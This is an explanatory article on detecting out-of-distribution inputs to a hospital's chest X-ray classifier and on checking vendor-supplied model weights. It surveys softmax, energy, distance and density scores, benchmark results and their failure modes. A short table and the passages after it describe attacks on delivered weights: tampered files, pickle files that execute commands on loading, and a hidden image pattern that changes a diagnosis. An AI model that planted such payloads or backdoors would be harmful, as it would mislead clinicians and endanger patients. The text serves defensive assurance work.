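# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and safely loading externally supplied model weights

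## What a deployed model takes from outside: inputs and weights

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. Loading external weights safely is the task of installing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, when another organisation produced them. The first subject developed in statistics and the second in computer security, but both matter when an organisation runs a model it did not train. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading X-rays cannot choose which images its staff will upload next year, and it did not help produce the software's weights. Problems with either the images or the weights tend to produce wrong answers that look ordinary.

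The running example is an imaginary hospital whose classifier takes a chest X-ray and returns a probability for each of three labels (normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis). The vendor sends new weights every few months, which is a common arrangement. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* (Qin, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) evaluated tuberculosis software that is updated at least once a year.

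### From weights to an answer

Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the public release of advanced models, describes them as defining a model's behaviour. They do so only together with an architecture, the fixed plan of which calculations happen in which order. After reviewing academic, regulatory and technical definitions, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, defined a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. When the hospital loads a new weight file, it replaces the numbers in the model but leaves the rest of the system unchanged, including any alarm threshold set for the old numbers.

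During training, an algorithm runs the model on thousands of labelled X-rays and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, in whatever direction reduces the error. After deployment the weights usually stay fixed. An X-ray then enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. Near the end this yields the features, a list of numbers that stands for the image inside the network. The final layer turns the features into one raw score, or logit, for each label, and a formula called softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

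$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis give 67%, 24% and 9%.

Now suppose someone uploads an X-ray of a hand. The file is a grid of brightness values like any other, so the model processes it as usual. If the logits are 4, 0.5 and 0, the screen shows "normal, 95%". Softmax has no output for "none of these", and its probabilities add up to 100% for any image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains that softmax probabilities are relative scores among the known classes and need not measure whether the input belongs to any of them. One class can get a high probability just because its logit happens to be much larger than the others.

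Some classifiers avoid the forced choice. The chest X-ray model in *Hybrid ConvNeXtV2–ViT Architecture with Ontology-Driven Explainability and Out-of-Distribution Awareness* (2026) computes fifteen separate disease probabilities, which can all be low at once. This is of limited help because a healthy chest can also produce fifteen low probabilities. Its developers expect limb X-rays to be submitted by mistake, and they added a separate detection layer to catch them.

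More training on chest X-rays would not settle how the model handles the hand, and Zhao gives a short proof of why. Take a set of inputs *A* that has zero probability under the training distribution but positive probability in use. Suppose two versions of the task agree on every input outside *A* and require opposite answers inside it. Both versions produce the same training data, so a learning algorithm that has only those data must return the same model for both, and that model is wrong on *A* in at least one version. The proof assumes that no outside knowledge links the answers on *A* to the rest, since the training examples alone cannot provide that link. The model also does not reliably become less confident on such inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the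 US Food and Drug Administration, warns that common kinds of network can give overly confident predictions for data very different from their training data.

### Training distribution and validity range

Most training assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Inputs from that distribution are in-distribution, and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). For the hospital's classifier, the training distribution might be chest X-rays of adult patients at a dozen hospitals, taken on those hospitals' machines.

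A model's validity range is the set of inputs and conditions for which there is evidence that it works acceptably. It can be wider than the training distribution in some places and narrower in others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network was right on 93.7% of the original test images. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when the images were brightened by a factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3, and 37.9% at a factor of 4. None of these factors marks an obvious limit to the validity range. A detector that rejected everything at factor 2 would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one. The network also got 127 of its own 50,000 training images wrong, although training images are as in-distribution as an input can be.

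The same researchers then asked how much a perfect OOD detector would help. They simulated one by using the known origin of each test image to flag every OOD image and nothing else, and ran it on 27 OOD datasets with two networks each. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new classes, which the network could not get right, the detector in most cases missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the OOD images were altered images or deliberate attacks. These shares depend on the mix of images in the test. In a hospital where hand X-rays are rare, most of the network's errors would be on ordinary images, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only a small share of them all.

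Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and Ω(*x*) the true one. As a yardstick for experiments this is clear and hard to fault. The hospital cannot apply it to the next patient, though, because it does not yet have the true answer. What it can write down is a validity range: these machines, these age groups, these test results. The definition also ties the scope to one particular set of weights. Different weights will probably be right on different images, so each update from the vendor moves the scope, and the evidence behind the old validity range no longer covers the model in use.

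*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes camera images that look valid and for which the model outputs a number with high confidence, even though the internal features it normally relies on are missing. Checks on the image and the output can both pass in that case.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Inputs can leave the training distribution in two main ways. In the first, covariate shift, the possible labels stay the same but the inputs look different, as when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the same diseases appear with different contrast. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, which it calls a distribution shift, from a test of Google's mammography system on British screening images. The system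 recommended recalling 10.9% of the women whose images came from a newer scanner model and 6.3% of those whose images came from the same manufacturer's older model. These rates do not show how many of the extra recalls were mistakes, and the two groups of women may also have differed.

Under semantic shift, the model receives a kind of input for which it has no label, such as the hand X-ray. An unfamiliar disease is more dangerous because the image still looks like a chest X-ray. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn of serious misdiagnosis when a medical model cannot detect such cases.

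Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) treats images with a changed appearance as in-distribution because a good classifier ought to handle them. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some changes hide or distort the visual cues on which a clinical decision depends, and that a model should not try to answer in those cases. The objection is persuasive for medicine. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that models for spotting COVID-19 in chest X-rays were accurate on images from sources they had trained on but performed poorly on images from new ones. The networks could pick up differences between X-ray machines instead of signs of disease. The hospital therefore needs to know whether anyone has tested the classifier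 on images from a new machine. A reported detection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers counted covariate shift as OOD.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) defines concept shift as a change in the correct labels while the inputs stay the same. For example, doctors may revise what counts as a suspicious shadow on an X-ray. The X-rays look the same as before, so no score computed from the image can reveal the change.

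### One image on its way through the hospital

A radiographer uploads an image. An intake check compares the information stored with it, such as body part, patient's age and machine, with the classifier's intended use. Kelly and colleagues kept human readers in place for mammograms that fell outside the intended use of Google's system. Stored information can be wrong, so an OOD detector also computes a score from the image itself. Higher scores here always mean more unusual images. If the score exceeds a threshold, the image goes to a radiologist without a machine reading. Otherwise, the classifier's three probabilities appear on the screen. A stream monitor also tracks the scores over days and weeks, because a new machine may shift every image slightly without pushing any score over the threshold.

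The detector can raise a false alarm by flagging an in-distribution image, which takes some of a radiologist's time, or it can miss an OOD image and let it through. Zamzmi and colleagues built a detector for a chest X-ray model and reported that it caught 98.4% of X-rays of other body parts. In a system meant for adults, it caught 85.4% of children's chest X-rays, which look much more like adult chest X-rays than images of other body parts do.

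Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. If three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD images score 3 and 5, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a detector with an excellent AUROC still performs badly if its threshold is in the wrong place.

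### Four questions about delivered weights

Failures can be accidental or deliberate. For inputs, Guérin and colleagues use intent to distinguish covariate shift from adversarial attack. An attacker makes changes too small for a person to notice, so that the model fails with high confidence. Past failures are a fair guide to how well a check will handle future accidents, but an attacker who can study the check will look for inputs or files that it misses.

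When the vendor's new weights arrive, the hospital has four questions to answer, and each can reveal a problem with an innocent or a hostile cause.

| Question | Accident | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the weights? | Staff download another model with a similar name | An impostor publishes a file under the vendor's name |
| Are they intact? | A dropped connection cuts the file short | Someone alters the file on a server |
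| Is opening them safe? | A malformed file crashes the loading program | The file carries instructions that run on loading |
| Do they behave as claimed? | The new scores no longer fit the old threshold | A hidden pattern in an image changes the diagnosis |

A hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, helps check that the file is intact. According to the US standards institute NIST, changing a single bit of the data yields a completely different fingerprint. If the hospital's result matches the one the vendor computed, the file arrived unchanged. This check detects a faulty download but not a file replaced by an intruder who controls the vendor's download page, because the intruder can replace the published hash too.

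A digital signature binds the hash to a sender. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. According to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*, the technique lets people verify the origin and integrity of data and keeps the signer from later denying the signature. The definition doesn't cover quality, so a validly signed model may still be a bad one that the vendor signed in good faith. Anyone who steals the vendor's key can also sign any file in the vendor's name.

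Whether a weights file is safe to open depends on its format. Some formats hold only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, while others, such as Python's pickle, can hold commands that the computer executes as it loads the file. These commands can be harmful even if the file has a valid signature. The weights themselves can also be bad, even when the format is harmless.

Behaviour is the hardest of the four to establish, because a person who opens a weight file sees a very long list of decimal numbers. Whether an AI model can do better is in dispute. Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights alone to name the game it had learned to play. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the complete weights of small image networks as plain text, with no tools and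 no way to run the networks. Claude recovered real structure, but several of its claims rested on tracing only part of a network and failed the researchers' checks. The dependable way for a hospital to check new weights is still to run them on images whose correct answers it has.

Genuine weights in an undamaged file can still cause problems. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a commercial tuberculosis classifier on X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for the disease. The newer version ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC (here for people with tuberculosis against those without) of 0.78 against 0.76, but it also gave higher scores overall. At the threshold that suited the old version, the new one found 17 more of the 280 cases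 but wrongly flagged 1,868 people, compared with 1,315 for the old one. It correctly cleared only 23.1% of people without tuberculosis, down from 45.8%, and the clinic would have needed 36% more laboratory tests. After the researchers raised the new version's threshold from 0.217 to 0.480, the two versions performed about equally.

*Beyond overall accuracy*, a later discussion of the same problem, advises clinics to treat a software update as a change to a clinical intervention. The hospital would keep the current version locked until it has tested the next one, run the new weights silently alongside the old ones, reset the thresholds, and make sure it can restore the old version. The OOD detector needs the same treatment as the classifier, because if it computes its scores from the network's features, new weights change those scores too, even for the same X-ray.

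## Scoring how unusual one input is

Most OOD scores reuse numbers a classifier already computes, such as its probabilities, logits or features. Researchers call these methods post-hoc because they work on a trained network without changing its weights. They suit the imaginary hospital, which cannot retrain the vendor's model. But some also need training-image statistics, which the vendor would have to supply.

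### Softmax confidence and energy

The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed treating a low top probability as a sign of an unfamiliar input. The score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$$

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs no extra data or storage. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading this probability as a measure of confidence, because their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The probabilities were more useful for ranking inputs. Real digits usually got even higher ones, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this work gave OOD detection its name,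 and MSP was still not an easy baseline to beat.

MSP is unaffected by the overall level of the logits because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Suppose a clear chest X-ray yields logits of 8, 2 and 1, and a photograph of a cat, uploaded by mistake, yields 2, −4 and −5. Each logit for the cat is 6 lower than the corresponding one for the X-ray, so the top probability is about 0.997 for both images and MSP cannot separate them.

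Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall size:

$$s_{E}(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature *T* is a constant, here 1. For the chest X-ray the exponentials add up to about 2,991, whose natural logarithm is 8.0, so the energy is −8.0. For the cat they add up to about 7.4, which gives an energy of −2.0. Energy therefore ranks the cat as more unusual. A short identity links the two scores when *T* = 1:

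$$\log \max_k p_k = s_E(x) + \max_k z_k$$

Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a larger top logit. These two effects largely cancel in the softmax probability, which is why MSP loses information, according to Liu and colleagues.

The reason to expect lower energy on familiar inputs lies in training. For an image with correct label *y*, the usual loss is

$$-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Reducing this loss raises the correct logit and lowers the others. On training images, the correct logit eventually dominates the sum, which makes the energy strongly negative. An unfamiliar image may match the network's learned patterns only weakly and so produce smaller logits. In one example, Liu and colleagues compared a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with a photograph of a house number. The top probabilities were 1.00 and 0.99, while the energies were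 −11.2 and −7.1.

Liu and colleagues compared the energy and MSP scores on six OOD datasets, with each threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. On average, energy missed 33% of the OOD images and MSP missed 51%. Energy improved the average AUROC much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and lowered it on two of the six datasets.

Adding 10 to every logit leaves this loss unchanged but lowers the energy by 10, so training does not directly control the energy. Familiar inputs often have low energy as a side effect of training, but this is not guaranteed. This weakens Liu and colleagues' claim that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs.

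Energy could easily fail at the hospital. The hand X-ray, with logits of 4, 0.5 and 0, has an energy of −4.0. A genuine but ambiguous chest X-ray with logits of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy of −2.4, so energy wrongly ranks it as more unusual than the hand X-ray. MSP gives the same wrong ranking, with scores of 0.33 for the chest X-ray and 0.05 for the hand X-ray.

According to *TriScore* (2026), one possible cause is that some classes get larger logits than others on ordinary data, whatever an image shows. It therefore subtracts each class's average logit on in-distribution images before computing the energy. If those averages were 5, 0 and 0 at the hospital, the energies would become −1.1 for the hand, −1.3 for the ambiguous chest and −3.4 for the clear chest. The hand would then have the highest energy, but by only 0.2.

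### Distances between features

Other scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. In 2018, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the Mahalanobis distance, a statistical measure from the 1930s, to the features of neural networks. The developer first runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class *c* to get a mean μ<sub>c</sub>. One covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If φ(*x*) is the feature vector of a new image, the score is its squared distance to the nearest class:

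$$s_{M}(x) = \min_c\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary images hardly vary. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, an image 4 units from the nearest mean along the first feature scores 16/4 = 4, while an image only 2 units away along the second scores 4/0.25 = 16.

The original method also nudged each image towards its nearest class and combined distances from several layers, but many later comparisons use only the formula above. Mahalanobis++, a 2025 refinement, rescales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances.

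A mean and a covariance describe a class well if its images form one compact cloud. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) dropped that assumption. The method rescales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image's vector *u* to the *k*-th closest training vector:

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert u - u_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

Using the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of the closest keeps one odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. The difference from Mahalanobis matters when a class has separate clusters. For example, if we ignore the rescaling, normal X-rays from bedside machines might have values near −3 on some feature, while those from fixed machines have values near +3. An image at 0 would then lie on the class mean and get a Mahalanobis score of zero, although the nearest training images are about 3 units away.

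### Density and reconstruction

A more direct approach is to model the images themselves with a density model, which estimates how probable each possible image is. Its OOD score is −log *p*(*x*). Liu and colleagues call density a natural choice but cite earlier evidence that densities from deep generative models are unreliable for this purpose, as the next section explains. Density models can also be hard to train, because a density must add up to 1 over all possible images, and nobody can compute that total exactly for X-rays.

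A reconstruction model compresses an image *x* and rebuilds it as *x̂*. The score is the error, for example ‖*x* − *x̂*‖². If the model learned only from chest X-rays, it should rebuild those well and images of hands badly. Hendrycks and Gimpel included an early detector of this type in their 2016 paper, and it beat MSP on some tasks but not all.

These models need extra training, but the hospital could do that with its own X-rays without the vendor's help. Scores from a fully separate model would also stay the same when the vendor sends new weights. But such a score contains no information about which images the classifier gets wrong.

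The storage sizes below are for ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 2,048 features, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training photographs. Each number is assumed to take four bytes.

| Score | Proposed for networks | What it needs besides the classifier | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2016 | Nothing | None |
| Energy | 2020 | Nothing | None |
| Mahalanobis | 2018 | Class means and a covariance matrix | About 25 MB |
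| Nearest neighbour | 2022 | The features of every training image | About 10.5 GB |
| Reconstruction | 2016 or earlier | In-distribution images for training | A second model |

An exhaustive nearest-neighbour search also takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per image, compared with about 6 million for the Mahalanobis score. Both scores depend on the model's features, which change with its weights, so for every new set of weights either the vendor would have to send new statistics or the hospital would have to compute them from its own X-rays.

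### How benchmarks compare the scores

Researchers compare detectors by showing a classifier images from collections it was not trained on. The most widely used protocol is OpenOOD, which *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended to large image collections. Its ImageNet test uses 45,000 in-distribution photographs and five OOD sets whose categories fall outside the 1,000 training classes.

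ImageNet's three far sets contain nature photographs (iNaturalist), textures (Textures) and assorted web images (OpenImage-O). The two near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that researchers picked by hand. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues sorted OOD sets by content, treating other objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. This distinction was too ambiguous for ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Low scores on the near sets are therefore partly a result of how the sets were grouped.

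OOD test data needs careful preparation. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from one OOD set because they overlapped with CIFAR classes, and reserved separate images for tuning because some earlier papers had tuned their detectors on the test images. They also excluded sets with obvious image artefacts, which make detection trivial. One excluded set, a resized version of the LSUN scene collection, was among the six that Liu and colleagues used to test the energy score. It showed the largest improvement of the six, with misses falling from 52% to 28%.

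Benchmarks report the AUROC and usually the false-positive rate at 95% (FPR95), which has two incompatible definitions. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images, and define FPR95 as the share of OOD images it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images, and define FPR95 as the share of in-distribution images it wrongly flags.

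Suppose 100 chest X-rays each have a different whole-number score from 1 to 100, and of 20 hand X-rays, 12 score above 95 and 19 score above 70. Liu and colleagues would set the threshold at 95, which accepts 95 of the chests but misses 8 of the 20 hands, giving an FPR95 of 40%. Zhang and colleagues would set it at 70, which catches 19 of the hands but flags 30 of the 100 chests, giving an FPR95 of 30%.

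The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results for one ResNet-50 with newer averages over eleven ImageNet networks from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026). The last column gives the share of OOD images the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution images.

| Score | Near AUROC, one network | Far AUROC, one network | Near AUROC, eleven networks | Far AUROC, eleven networks | Missed, eleven networks |
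|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 61% |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 63% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 46% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 57% |
| VarRatio | not tested | not tested | 0.82 | 0.94 | 42% |

Lee and Kang used the Mahalanobis++ version, so the big improvement in that row comes from a changed formula as well as different networks. They also gave the nearest-neighbour score an advantage by choosing the best *k* for each network on the test sets themselves. VarRatio is their own score. If *d*<sub>c</sub> is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c*, it is

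$$s_{\text{VR}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c - \log \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c)$$

A familiar image lies close to one class and at widely varying distances from the rest, so both terms lower its score. The hospital's classifier has only three classes, so the variance of the distances would probably be less informative than it would be with a thousand classes.

Energy matched or beat MSP on the single ResNet-50, but it did worse in both groups across the eleven networks. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.525, barely better than chance, to 0.904, depending on the network. Even VarRatio missed 42% of the OOD images, too many for a hospital to rely on the detector alone.

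Results also depend heavily on the OOD set. ReAct, a 2021 method, clips unusually large features before computing the energy. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), it reached an AUROC of about 0.73 on SSB-hard and 0.95 on iNaturalist with the same ResNet-50. Scores vary by OOD set even for detectors built on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.84 on NINCO and 0.97 on Textures.

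Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no overall winner. ASH, which prunes and rescales features, had the best ImageNet results of the post-hoc methods, scoring 0.78 on near inputs and 0.96 on far ones. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 0.75 and 0.78, while nearest neighbour scored 0.91 and 0.93. All methods performed worse when the test also included blurred, restyled or otherwise altered photographs of known classes, which the detector was supposed to accept. The hospital's detector would have a similar problem with images from a new X-ray machine.

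### Training a detector on known outliers

A developer who already has some OOD images may want to train a detector on them. Lee and Kang measured how well such a detector works on other kinds of OOD image. They split each OOD dataset in half, fitted a detector on one half and tested it on the other. They then fitted the detector on the remaining OOD datasets and tested it on the same test half.

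A linear detector on the features of the ImageNet networks had an average AUROC of 0.989 when its training data included other images from the test dataset, and 0.917 when it did not. At a 5% false alarm rate, its miss rate rose from 5% to 35% without those images. On CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, the AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747. VarRatio scored 0.808 there without any fitting.

Most of the apparent gain came from recognising a particular dataset. For a linear detector, Lee and Kang derived a formula for the loss. Let Δ<sub>t</sub> be the displacement from the average in-distribution features to the average features of OOD dataset *t*, and θ<sub>t</sub> the angle between it and the average displacement of the other OOD datasets. With lengths and angles measured in the Mahalanobis way, the separation between in-distribution and OOD images shrinks by

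$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

The separation is unchanged if the new outliers lie in the same direction as the old ones, halves if the two directions are 60 degrees apart, and disappears at 90 degrees. This formula's predicted ranking had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured losses in separation.

The hospital should therefore ask what data a vendor used to train its detector. If the vendor used hand X-rays, a good result on new hand X-rays is weak evidence that the detector will catch X-rays of feet or children's chests. Light tuning is safer, since choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation set did not measurably inflate results in Lee and Kang's tests.

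### One architecture trained 56 ways

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated the effect of training from that of architecture by collecting 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each version with eight OOD datasets, ranging from SSB-hard to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

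Krumpl and colleagues found almost no overall correlation between a classifier's accuracy and its AUROC as a detector, contrary to the common assumption that more accurate classifiers make better detectors. They used Spearman's correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.04 over all models and detectors, 0.38 among models up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy of 76.2%, and −0.08 among those at or above that accuracy.

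The positive part of the trend is hard to interpret because most of the less accurate models had trained on adversarial images, which may itself affect detection. The decline among the most accurate models is also very slight on average. The results justify ignoring accuracy as a guide to detection, but they do not show that higher accuracy harms detection.

Some training methods that raise accuracy seem to harm particular detectors. Examples are MixUp, which blends pairs of training images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Krumpl and colleagues found that such methods compress the features and narrow the range of top logits, so in-distribution and OOD images overlap more. Scores that depend on large logits or large features degrade most.

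The researchers also divided the variation in AUROC by cause. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of it and the pairing of model with detector for 21%, far more than either the model or the detector on its own. When they left out the near-OOD images, on which nearly every combination did poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%. A published ranking of detectors is therefore a poor guide to how they will perform on a network with an unusual training recipe.

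SCALE, which rescales features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely between models. Several methods of this kind did best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50, probably because their developers designed them using that model. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics from many layers with their usual values, had a slightly worse average rank, 6.5, but its results varied much less.

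Krumpl and colleagues also checked how the scores treat in-distribution images that the classifier gets wrong.

| AUROC for separating | MSP | Nearest neighbour | GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images from correctly classified ones | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| OOD images from misclassified ones | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Misclassified images from correctly classified ones | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.50 |

MSP is flawed as an OOD detector because it confuses difficult familiar images with unfamiliar ones. But that confusion is useful if a monitor is meant to catch the classifier's errors, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. GRAM is no better than chance at finding those errors on ordinary images. A hospital that wants warnings about both unfamiliar images and likely errors may need two scores.

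Krumpl and colleagues studied only one architecture in depth, although a smaller check on vision transformers, a newer type of network, supported their main findings. The result matters for software updates because, if the vendor adopts a new training recipe, the next classifier may read X-rays better while the hospital's old detector gets worse, even with the same architecture and detector formula.

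### When a score points the wrong way

In *SABRE* (2026), Wisell and Sekeh report a more serious failure. They used the same CLIP image encoder to test nine detectors on ordinary photographs and on microscope images of bowel tissue. In the tissue test, they treated five tissue types as in-distribution and three others as OOD. One of the detectors, maximum concept matching (MCM), compares an image with the names of the known classes and gives a higher score when no name matches much better than the others.

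| Score | AUROC on photographs (iNaturalist as OOD) | AUROC on bowel tissue |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Energy | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| MSP | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.93 | 0.80 |

An AUROC of 0.31 means that in about 69% of pairs, the familiar tissue scores as more unusual than the unfamiliar tissue. Changing the threshold cannot correct this ranking. Reversing the score would help, but knowing to reverse it requires labelled tissue images.

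Wisell and Sekeh attribute the inversion to the encoder representing the domain poorly. When they switched to BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and captions, every score improved on tissue, but the scores based on confidence or class names were still the weakest.

Their remedy starts with a small labelled sample from the new domain, containing in-distribution and OOD images. The system measures each detector's AUROC *A*<sub>m</sub> on that sample and gives the detector a weight of

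$$w_m = \max(0,\; 2A_m - 1)$$

To make the detectors' scores comparable, the system converts each one to its percentile among in-distribution calibration images, then takes a weighted average. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 has a weight of 0.6, and one with an AUROC of 0.5 or lower has a weight of zero. For example, if Mahalanobis puts an odd tissue sample at the 95th percentile and MCM, which is inverted (its AUROC is below 0.5), puts it at the 10th, a plain average gives 52.5, which looks ordinary. The weighted average is 95 because MCM's weight is zero.

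SABRE adds three language-model agents, which choose up to three detectors for each image, summarise the evidence and manage the weights. On bowel tissue, using the calibration weights raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.763. The agents' choice of detectors made no visible difference there, since picking detectors at random with the same weights gave 0.766 and used slightly fewer per image. The best single detector reached 0.799, so a hospital with a labelled sample could probably do about as well by testing several detectors on it and keeping the best.

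The calibration sample can be small, and 50 labelled images were enough in one test. But it has to include OOD examples, and in the bowel tissue test these came from the same three tissue types as the outliers in the final evaluation. It is unclear whether the weights would suit a fourth type, and Lee and Kang's results are a reason for caution. Calibration also cannot help when every available score is weak. With the same encoder on a set of stomach tissue images, no detector exceeded 0.55, and SABRE reached only 0.51.

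## Why such scores miss some unfamiliar inputs

No detector that Wisell and Sekeh tried on stomach tissue did much better than chance. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many such failures follow from what the scores measure, so a better formula cannot remove them. Scores based on logits measure how unsure the model is about which known label to choose, and scores based on features measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Neither measures whether the image came from a different source than the training data, which is what the hospital wants to know. The model can label an OOD image confidently even though it is unfamiliar, and the image's features can lie close to those of the training images. The model can also be unsure how to label an image from the same source as the training data.

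### A classifier that never learned to tell cats from dogs

Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it labelled 95% of test images correctly. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. This is probably because fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training never rewarded a feature that separates cats from dogs. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. The hospital's classifier could similarly fail on a fungal infection that resembles tuberculosis, because it never needed to learn the difference to assign its three labels.

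Logit scores also raise false alarms on ordinary images that are hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the model's prediction is uncertain. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as the in-distribution set, logit scores separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution ones.

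### How much the features could reveal

A feature-based detector can fail because the features lack the necessary information or because the score uses them badly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of in-distribution and OOD images, then tested it on other images from the same sets. They call it the oracle because a real detector is not trained on the OOD images it has to detect. They treat its AUROC as the ceiling for every feature-based method and the remaining error as irreducible. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. The ceiling is approximate, since a detector with a curved boundary could in principle do better.

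Most real detectors fall well short of this ceiling. Only a few of a network's hundreds or thousands of feature dimensions distinguish a particular OOD set. Li and colleagues looked for the useful ones with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the in-distribution and OOD features together and kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

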